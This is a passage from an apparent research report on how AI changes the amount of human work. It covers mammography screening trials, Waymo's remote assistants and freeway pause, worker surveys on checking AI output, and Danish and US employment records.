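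The saving also depends on which scores people decide to send to a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists savings from 38% to 63%, some of them simulated, and argues that they reflect this choice rather than the technology. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in routine use in Denmark, AI cut readers' workload by a third while they found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

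Programmes may well fill the saved time with more work. Guidelines now recommend screening for some women in their forties and early seventies, and this is expected to add to radiologists' workload, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. With MASAI's method, a programme could screen 80% more women with the same number of readings. In remarks published by AJMC, Gommers suggests that radiologists could use the time to do other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times.

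MASAI also can't show whether radiologists will stay as careful after years of reading with AI. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow. This worry is reasonable, because wrong AI advice has misled radiologists in experiments, and endoscopists who got used to AI seem to have become somewhat less skilled at working without it.

### One assistant for 43 cars

Driverless taxis go further in removing human supervision, because only the passengers watch most of the journey. Companies employ remote assistants to help when a car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

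Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, described how human assistants help its cars in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. The car sends a request, and the next available assistant with the right training answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle. Some requests are only to check whether the car is clean or a passenger is still inside. The software decides whether to follow the advice, and the exchange usually takes seconds. The software resolves most of these problems before the assistant answers.

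A remote driver would steer and brake. Most of Waymo's assistants can't do this, but a few can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo said nobody had used this function outside training. Tesla lets its assistants drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The company provided over 400,000 rides a week.

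The ratio of 43 cars per assistant understates the assistants' work, because many of the cars are parked, charging or waiting at any given moment. A fairer measure is assistants' time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports 3.8 million passenger hours over 14 million trips, so the average ride lasts about 16 minutes. Each assistant therefore covers about nine rides in progress on average.

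That is still a large fall. Human drivers would need at least 16 minutes per ride, plus the time between passengers. For 400,000 rides a week, this comes to at least 2,700 full-time drivers, compared with the equivalent of about 290 full-time assistants.

The 1.8 minutes include time assistants spend waiting for requests, so they don't show how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose that frequency. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen substantially and that it will adjust its staffing to match. The staffing figures may already be out of date, since FutureSearch puts Waymo's weekly driverless miles at about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 6 million by late November.

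Assistants can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but the software didn't do so in this case.

### Cleaners, mechanics and test drivers

Remote assistants are a small part of the staff who support the fleet. Waymo's letter also mentions mechanics, electricians, security guards, service specialists who get cars ready for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. A separate team of senior assistants, included in the figure of 70, deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Neither the letter nor *Advice, not control* gives the number of people who clean the cars, recover them from the roadside or map the streets.

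These jobs could offset much of the saving. After subtracting remote assistance, the saving is about 14.5 minutes of labour per ride, or 2,400 full-time jobs across all rides. Waymo says in its letter that it is "creating thousands of jobs" in the United States. Taken at face value, that means the saving might be close to zero.

There are good reasons not to take Waymo's jobs figure at face value. Ordinary taxis need mechanics too, and some of the new jobs involve building depots or testing cars for future services, which wouldn't grow with every extra ride. Waymo also had an interest in reporting a large number of American jobs to a senator. Driverless taxis very likely need less labour per ride than taxis with drivers, but working out how much less would require the missing figures. Other people also now do part of the driver's old job, such as wiping down the back seat or dealing with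 a flat tyre.

### The freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars could still use surface streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

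This was the second such pause of the year. In June, Waymo had recalled the software in nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in construction zones in April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Its cars were driving about 3.9 million miles a week, so Waymo stopped its whole freeway service over roughly one reported incident for every 2.6 million miles driven, though the rate per freeway mile must be higher.

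Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of failure. Assistants respond when the software sends a request, but software that doesn't recognise a construction zone may not send one. This is Bainbridge's problem of the failed alarm. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, published by Roads & Bridges, reports that in some of the earlier incidents the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Having more assistants might not have prevented any of the incidents.

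Some of the human work then returned to the car. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing would continue with trained specialists. If a taxi driver entered a closed lane, the firm could retrain or dismiss that driver, but all of Waymo's cars run similar software, so a fault in one is a reason to stop them all. The company can therefore lose much of its labour saving at once.

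The pause affected only freeway rides, which Waymo had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The pause brought people back for that type of road, but city rides still needed no drivers, so the rest of the labour saving remained.

### Why the work fell and why people stayed

In both services, somebody measured how often the new arrangement failed. MASAI's researchers followed the women for at least two years to find cancers that screening had missed. Waymo's letter reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas, over 127 million miles. The comparison is the company's own, but crashes are hard to hide and other people can check the count. Few offices have a similar measure for AI-written briefs, so their managers can't easily tell which checks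 they could safely drop.

The tasks are also narrow. A radiologist decides whether to recall a woman, and a taxi drives to an address. Nobody has to write a new brief for each case, because the scan goes to the AI automatically and the passenger enters a destination.

Both services also plan for times when the AI is uncertain or unavailable. In MASAI, a second reader checked high-risk scans and the 0.7% of scans that the program failed to score. Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they lose their connection to the assistants. These fallbacks let a few people cover many cases, as long as the system detects when one is needed. MASAI was safer in this respect, because a radiologist still looked at the scans the AI had wrongly rated as low-risk.

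Unusual events are harder to plan for. Roads & Bridges lists earlier Waymo recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. Each recall may fix the problem, but engineers have to find the cause, and test drivers may have to go back on the road. This work per ride should fall if the number of rides grows faster than the number of new problems.

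Laws can require more staff than the error rate would justify. Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists for each scan, which rules out MASAI's approach until the rule changes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes 2026 rules for driverless cars that regulate the quality of supervision by setting standards for remote staff. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

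## What workers report and what observers see in workplaces

Most office work has no standard unit to count, such as a scan or a taxi ride. An analyst's week mixes briefs, emails and meetings, and few firms logged how long each took before AI arrived. Researchers therefore ask workers how their time has changed, or spend months in an office watching them. Both methods cover whole jobs, so they can detect work that AI adds or moves to a colleague, which trials easily miss, but they are much worse than trials at measuring time.

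### Less time writing code

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional software engineers, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025. The first had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 taking part in both. The engineers rated how much time they felt they spent on each of six tasks when using an AI coding assistant, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same.

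In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing code was the only task with an average above 3, at 3.03 in the first round and 3.15 in the second. The average for testing stayed below 3, so engineers felt that AI saved them time on testing too.

Taken at face value, these answers suggest that AI removed more work than it turned into checking. Vella and Blincoe had expected more engineers to report extra time on testing and review, and they suggest that people may not recognise all the checking they do. An engineer who reads a suggested line and decides whether to keep it is checking AI output, but may think of this as part of writing code. The questionnaire named the six tasks without defining them, so each engineer decided what counted as "reviewing".

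Vella and Blincoe propose a new category for this hidden effort, *supervisory engineering work*, which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. These tasks closely match briefing, checking and correcting. They argue that the category is broader than code review. A reviewer usually reads a colleague's finished change, whereas these engineers judged code while they were still writing it, and directing starts before there is anything to review. One engineer described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". The category makes sense, but it came from the engineers' written comments, and no question measured how much time the work takes.

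The best statistical evidence of a shift towards checking comes from the 88 engineers who rated every task in both rounds. Vella and Blincoe found that the average rating for reviewing, testing and debugging code was 0.26 higher than the average for designing, writing and refactoring it in the first round, and 0.53 higher in the second. However, the average for the three checking tasks rose only from 2.77 to 2.92, which is still below 3, so these engineers still felt that AI saved them a little time on checking, though less than it had six months earlier.

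Ratings also can't be turned into hours. Suppose an engineer used to spend 15 hours a week writing code and 5 reviewing it. If AI cuts the writing by a third and adds a fifth to the reviewing, the engineer saves four hours a week. If the reviewing doubles instead, the engineer saves nothing. In either case, the engineer could truthfully report less writing and more reviewing.

In both rounds, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Over the same six months, the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, their mental effort or the feedback they got while working rose from 14% to 27%. Concentration was the most common complaint. One engineer wrote of being less "in the zone" because they switched between tasks while the AI produced code. Those who reported any of these problems were still a minority, and the average engineer thought AI had improved all three.

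The survey covered only people who were still using AI, so it excluded anyone who had tried it and given up. It also took place before most engineers had agents that could work alone for long periods. Such agents probably leave engineers with less code to write and more work to supervise.

One interviewee in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported reading AI output line by line because they were accountable for it. They also felt they had to work harder with AI, partly because being able to do more made them feel that they should.

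### Eight months inside one firm

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye saw that pressure to do more throughout a US technology firm with about 200 employees, which they studied from April to December 2025. They describe their findings in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a Harvard Business Review article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted. They observed people at work two days a week, followed the firm's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The firm paid for AI subscriptions but didn't make anyone use them.

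Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers started writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. The firm might previously have hired someone to do some of this work.

It also made work for the engineers, who had to review and correct what their colleagues produced. Some coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding", which means describing a program to an AI and largely accepting the code it writes. Others finished changes that colleagues had left half done. A lot of this help happened in chat threads or at somebody's desk, so it probably wouldn't appear in a record of assigned tasks.

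Suppose a designer spends 90 minutes with an AI on a change that an engineer would have made in 60, and the engineer then spends 20 minutes correcting it. The engineer saves 40 minutes, but the firm uses 50 more minutes of labour. That may still be worthwhile if engineers are scarcer than designers. If nobody would otherwise have made the change, all 110 minutes are new work.

Work spread into more of the day because prompting an AI takes so little effort. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks. Each prompt took moments, but together they left fewer real breaks. People also kept several tasks going at once, for example by writing code by hand while an AI produced another version, or by running several agents in parallel. While an agent ran, people at this firm often started something else and kept switching back to check on it, although a 40-minute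 run could in principle have given them 40 minutes off.

In an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school, Ye said the biggest surprise was how differently people described single moments and their work as a whole. They described momentum and new abilities while prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier and more stretched when they looked back over a longer period. The same worker could therefore give opposite answers to survey questions about a single task and about a whole month.

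Watching people at work helps researchers discover tasks that AI adds, especially small ones that workers wouldn't think to mention, but it is a poor way to measure how much work AI adds. Ranganathan and Ye don't report hours worked before and after AI adoption, and they had no comparison group. A product launch or a staff shortage could also have made people busier during 2025. The employees who eagerly took on extra tasks may be ambitious people who would have expanded their jobs in other ways without AI. The research is unfinished and covers only one firm, so the claim that AI tools "consistently" intensify work is too broad.

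Microsoft's Copilot experiment, which did have a comparison group, found no such widening of jobs. But few people on each team had Copilot, whereas everyone at this firm could use AI. Jobs may change more once a whole team has the tools, because a designer who starts writing code needs engineers who will accept it.

### Where Korean workers' time went

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports modest time savings in a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers, conducted in May and June 2025 and weighted to represent the country's workforce. Just over half had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. Those recent users said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them reported little or no change, while a few reported savings of more than 20%.

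Workers in the survey first chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation, then estimated how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took. This is easier than estimating a total for a whole job, and it showed that a single task typically accounted for about 70% of the time a user saved.

Workers also estimated their current output on each task, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people who saved more time didn't report larger gains in output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the benefit as "on-the-job leisure", meaning breaks and idle time at work. This fits their finding that people who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even after accounting for changes in output.

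But output could have risen even with a correlation near zero, for example if everyone produced about 10% more regardless of how much time they saved. The survey also counts saved time that people spend on more work as output, not as a saving. An analyst who halves the time per brief and writes twice as many would report no change in hours and a doubled output of 200. Errors in people's guesses would weaken the correlation further.

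Extra leisure also accounts for only about a third of the hour and a half saved. Breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Some people may have gone home earlier, and others may have estimated their time badly. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and 40% of these said they weren't yet used to the tools. These answers don't suggest that they were finishing early and relaxing.

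The survey is still good evidence that saved time doesn't automatically become more work. Suh and Oh suggest that salaried workers often have a fixed amount to produce, so they can finish it and slow down. The US technology firm probably had a long list of things its staff wanted to build. Whether workers fill saved time with more work seems to depend on how much is waiting and whether they have a reason to start it.

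### The hours spent on "botsitting"

Glean, a company that sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026 and is reported in *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026). On average, workers said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours supervising AI, or "botsitting".

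People surveyed by Glean reported spending 37% of their time with AI on making it usable, or "botsitting", 36% on using it to produce work, and 27% on learning tools or building agents. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* breaks most of the botsitting down into 2.3 hours of giving the AI context, 2.2 hours of supervising its output and 1.7 hours of debugging. Apart from switching between tools, botsitting is mostly briefing, checking and correcting.

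Glean says that botsitting uses up more than half of the 11 hours a week that workers report saving. That is true only if workers left out supervision time when they estimated their savings, in which case the real saving is 4.6 hours. If they had already allowed for it, the real saving is 11 hours, and subtracting the 6.4 hours of botsitting counts it twice. Neither publication gives the wording of the question, which could settle this.

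Glean also has a commercial interest in the survey's results. It sells software that connects AI to a company's documents and data, and missing context is the largest item in its breakdown of botsitting. Its recommendation, "grounding AI in enterprise context", roughly describes its own product. This doesn't make the survey wrong, and workers who have to explain which spreadsheet is current will recognise the problem. But Glean had a reason to ask about this kind of effort and to present it as waste, though it acknowledges that some botsitting is part of responsible AI use.

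Eleven hours is also about seven times the saving that Korean users reported. Glean surveyed only people who work mainly on computers, about seven months later, when the tools were better. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but its size also suggests that such estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* indicates that many workers still hand over little or nothing. Its July 2026 survey covered 1,106 employed US adults from a panel recruited by sampling postal addresses.

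### Knowing when to stop checking

Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision support at Georgia Tech, argues that it is hard to tell when checking AI output is finished, whereas counting supervision hours treats checking as a task with an end, like drafting. She makes this argument in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished. She calls the time and mental energy spent judging AI output the "verification burden", citing a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

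Someone writing a brief can usually tell when it is good enough, but someone checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this with airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. Even if the first ten figures in a brief match the filings, the eleventh may be wrong. A checker who finds an error also has to correct it and then check the correction.

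In principle, a checker could work out when to stop. Take the earlier running example, in which one AI result in four is wrong and a check takes 15 minutes, but suppose that each check now catches only 60% of errors. Another check is worth doing if the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the time the error would cost later, comes to more than 15 minutes:

| Checks so far, all finding nothing | Chance that an error remains | Chance that the next check finds it | Next check is worthwhile if the error would cost |
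|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 15% | More than 1 hour 40 minutes |
| One | 12% | 7% | More than about 3½ hours |
| Two | 5% | 3% | More than about 8 hours |

By this reasoning, an internal email might not be worth even one check, while a brief for an important client might need three. But the worker has to know how often the AI is wrong, how many errors a check catches and how much trouble an error would cause, and few people know any of these. The table also assumes that each check has an independent 60% chance of catching the error. People who reread a page with the same wrong idea in mind will probably miss the same mistake, so changing the method of checking may help more than repeating it.

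Checkers are tempted to stop early because an hour of checking may find nothing wrong, while writing produces visible progress. Feigh also cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake if fixing it took more work. A checker who finds that a brief's central comparison is wrong may therefore be tempted to tidy only the wording.

Part of the burden comes from being responsible for work that someone else did. Feigh traces this idea to David Woods, who in 1985 described a "double bind" in which automation has practical control but the person remains responsible. According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, people who oversee AI agents need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it and step in before small problems grow. If an employer makes staff answer for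 an agent's work without meeting these needs, the arrangement mostly just determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong.

Feigh's claim that studies haven't established a universal verification "tax" is a fair reading of the evidence. She lists METR's 19% slowdown among her examples and says that completion times rose when a verification step was included. METR didn't add such a step, and the developers in its study spent too little time reviewing AI output for that alone to explain the slowdown. The example supports her point that fast output doesn't guarantee fast work, but it doesn't show that verification caused the delay.

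### When a colleague does the checking

If the person who delegates a task to AI stops checking too early, a colleague may have to finish the work. AI output that only looks finished is called workslop. *AI Debt* compares passing it on to borrowing, because the person who skips the check saves time now, but the work left over grows until someone does it, often someone else. The paper argues that organisations should measure AI's effects across a whole workflow instead of adding up what each user saves.

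Attempts to estimate the cost of workslop have been less careful. Patheos' *How “AI Workslop” Is Draining Modern Enterprises* repeats an estimate from the BetterUp and Stanford research that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people about $9 million a year. That estimate counts as wasted all of the nearly two hours that recipients said they spent on each instance. Counting only the roughly 20 minutes that AI added would reduce the cost to about $1.5 million, if the other assumptions stay the same.

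Managers seem to do more than their share of fixing poor AI-assisted work. In a commercial survey of US workers, Founder Reports' *How AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* found that managers and senior leaders were more likely than other staff to have to redo work that relied too heavily on AI. This would happen even if everybody produced equally poor work, because a manager with eight staff receives work from eight people. The time saved and the time lost therefore often appear at different levels of a firm. If eight people each save an hour a week and their manager spends two extra hours fixing their work, the firm still saves six hours, but the manager would notice only the extra work.

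Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that overloaded expert reviewers may resign and may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI output more and approve it faster. The firm would then record less time spent on review, which its managers could mistake for greater efficiency.

AI errors sometimes reach clients. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes how Deloitte Australia apologised for a A$440,000 government report that contained several AI-generated errors. Someone had to trace those errors, and the fee should already have covered that work.

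Lockey and Gillespie also report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults, and about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. The two findings can both be true, because a person who checks nine results in ten belongs to both groups. Neither figure shows how many results go unchecked, or whether people skip the ones that matter least.

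Glean has a similar problem with its claim that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", its word for passing on AI work they haven't properly reviewed or don't understand. Glean also counts using unapproved software, although an employee could use an unapproved chatbot and check every word. In its narrower figures, which are more informative, 41% sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain, and 12% knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong.

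### Why people misjudge savings and checking

People can unintentionally overstate how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's study felt faster with AI but were slower. To estimate a saving, people have to guess how long the task would have taken by hand, and they may underestimate the time they spent with AI because easy work tends to feel quick. They also can't subtract the time a colleague later spends on corrections if they never hear about it. And they may count time saved on tasks they would never have done by hand.

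Other errors make savings look too small. Once AI has done a chore for a year, people may stop thinking of it as time saved, just as they no longer count the hours a spreadsheet saves on adding up columns. In Glean's survey, about a third of workers said they hid their use of AI, and a similar share said they downplayed how much it helped. Workers have a reason to do this if they expect a manager to fill any time they save with more tasks.

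Reports of checking are just as unreliable. Most people know they are supposed to check AI output, so some will say they do when they don't. A mistake that took all afternoon to find is also easier to remember than 20 drafts that were fine. On the other hand, people may not count the quick judgements that Vella and Blincoe describe as checking, and an engineer who helps a designer with AI-written code may remember it as a chat. Glean's survey, by contrast, listed debugging and supervising as separate activities, which reminds people of effort they might otherwise have forgotten.

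Better questions would reduce some of these errors. Researchers could ask about the last task a person delegated, which is easier to remember than an average week, and ask whoever received the result how long they spent on it. None of these surveys matched senders with recipients in this way, so none can show whether delegating saved the sender more time than it added for the recipient.

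## Employment, hours and earnings records

Tax and payroll records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they show only how many people work, for how long and for what pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) adds detail for Denmark by linking workers' survey answers about AI to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupations.

In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the latest survey. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 60% had used a chatbot for work.

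### Users and non-users in Denmark

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much users' and non-users' outcomes changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, any extra change among users is the effect of AI.

The method matters here because AI users already earned more before ChatGPT was released. Users whose employers encouraged them to use AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and without the earlier records, this gap could be mistaken for an effect of using AI on pay.

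Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%, which for hours is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use, had no detectable change in earnings.

Workplaces that encouraged AI use didn't grow or shrink compared with others, and they hired and lost staff at about the same rate.

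This comparison would miss an effect that changed hours equally for users and non-users. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, since the 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark. Almost all non-users also said AI hadn't affected their earnings.

AI users changed occupation somewhat more often, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But most of those other Danes presumably stayed in the same occupation, and people often switch because the new job pays more, so AI may explain little of the difference.

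### Who took on oversight

AI changed what some people did at work, but their hours stayed the same. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, that AI had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers. In the 2026 version, about 8% of users had new tasks at workplaces that did nothing to promote AI, compared with about 18% where employers encouraged its use, provided a chatbot and offered training.

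Workers described these tasks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the AI-related ones into three groups. About 42% involved generating content, such as drafting product descriptions. Overseeing AI accounted for 35%, and 26% involved integrating it into the workplace, for example by adapting a coding assistant to a company's projects.

These are shares of tasks, but they allow a rough estimate of how many workers took on oversight. If each of the 8.4% had one new task and 35% of those tasks were oversight, about 3% of workers would have taken it on. Some of the new tasks were not directly related to AI, so 2% is probably closer. By the same reasoning, at most about 6% of users at the most supportive workplaces took on oversight.

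Oversight here includes both reviewing AI output and making sure that people use AI legally and ethically. Overseeing legal and ethical use was most common in teaching and law, and among workers whose employers had trained them to use AI. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI. About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. This work arose because students had delegated their homework to AI, not because the teachers had delegated anything.

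The estimate of 2% to 3% probably misses a lot of ordinary supervision, because the survey asked about new tasks. An analyst who used to write a brief and now corrects an AI's draft may still describe the task as producing a brief, and so report nothing new.

### Why hours didn't change

If the working week stays the same length after workers start using AI, the AI may have saved too little time to notice, or workers may have filled the saved time with other work or spent it supervising the AI.

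Users reported saving only about 3% of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, partly because the typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth working day. But the small savings can't fully explain why the study found no reduction in hours. It could rule out changes above 2%, so it should have detected a cut of the full 3%.

Recorded hours may miss some of the change, because a salaried employee who leaves early on Friday may still have the same hours on record.

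The survey answers best support the second account. Among Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, about 30% said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure. Some may have been reluctant to report longer breaks in a survey run with the national statistics office, and Suh and Oh's Korean survey did find an increase in idle time.

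The third story is harder to test because supervision may already have reduced the savings people reported. Humlum and Vestergaard describe an earlier experiment in which people with ChatGPT spent about 3 minutes on a writing task before pasting in a large block of text, then another 14 minutes editing it. They finished 10 minutes faster than people without AI, who must therefore have taken about 27 minutes. Without the editing, AI would have saved about 24 minutes. This supervision took up more than half of that time, but a survey of time saved would have recorded only the remaining 10 minutes.

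The Danish workers seem to have filled most of the time they saved with more work. The survey can't show how much more time they would have saved without supervision, and some of the "other tasks" may also have been supervision. Workers who reported larger savings were also more likely to report new tasks.

These findings are mainly about chatbots. The records end in December 2024, before many developers moved to agents that can work alone for long periods. At that time, about 80% of the users in the survey used ChatGPT, often alongside other chatbots. An agent that completes a whole task could save far more than 3% of someone's week, and the Danish data can't show how that would affect their hours.

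Employers may also take years to adjust. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

American payroll data, which extend 18 months past the Danish records, show a change only among the youngest workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could affect and divides them into five groups.

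| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | About 11% lower |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | About 10% higher |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About 10% higher |
| All ages, most exposed group | About 4% higher |
| All ages and occupations | About 6% higher |

For every 100 young workers in jobs exposed to AI in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If these jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, there would have been 110. The shortfall is 19%, which is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025.

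The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave exposed jobs. Total employment kept growing, so these records don't show AI causing job losses across the economy.

### Removing the drafting and keeping the check

One would expect this pattern if AI removed the work of doing a task but left the work of supervising it. Suppose five junior analysts write briefs and a manager checks them. The manager starts giving some of the briefs to an AI, but still has to explain what each one is for and check the figures. When two of the juniors leave, the firm doesn't replace them. It then has two fewer junior analysts on its payroll and the same number of managers.

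In this example, the juniors' drafting work is gone. The manager used to supervise people and now partly supervises a machine, but doesn't necessarily do more supervision than before.

Differences between occupations give this explanation some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate automation, where AI does the task, from uses where it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations with a lot of automation, and this link was weaker among older workers. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people more often used AI as a helper. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through experience, which would protect senior staff.

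Payroll records contain job titles, not tasks, so they can't show that senior staff are supervising AI. Firms may keep senior staff because they know the clients. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is also easier than dismissing someone, so a firm that wanted to cut costs for any reason might stop hiring first. This would hurt young people most because they are looking for a first job. If AI is the reason firms stop hiring, they will eventually need to find people who learned to check briefs without having spent years writing them.

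### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The strongest argument for caution is that exposed occupations employ many more graduates, who may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this relative fall to 9 points, and to 6 in a second sample, where it could be due to chance.

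It isn't clear which figure is better. The smaller one is better if graduates are struggling because of the pandemic, but if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Some of the fall was also a return to normal. Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, gaining 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020, but they have since lost 30. The end of the boom explains 13 of the points lost, but not the other 17.

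Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed the gap on interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. This explanation now looks weak, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates started to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity relies on older data, mostly reflects industries that produce goods, and may work less well for office jobs.

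Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports on research suggesting that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. In the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduces the fall only from 18 points to 15. But the economists Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that allowing for remote work weakened the link with AI much more.

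The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, a national survey showed young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs falling by about 2 points relative to the least exposed, which could be due to chance. The ADP data showed a fall of 13 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average. If young people found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample, the work moved to other employers instead of disappearing.

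Evidence from other countries is mixed. In the United Kingdom, researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs since 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In Canada, however, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

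A more direct test is whether young workers' employment falls faster at firms that use AI. In Denmark, employment of young people also fell in several occupations exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged its use than at others. Even the largest effect compatible with the data would explain less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of these jobs.

An American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, which AI World summarises, found the opposite. It covered 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for people to integrate the technology. Junior hiring at adopting firms slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing.

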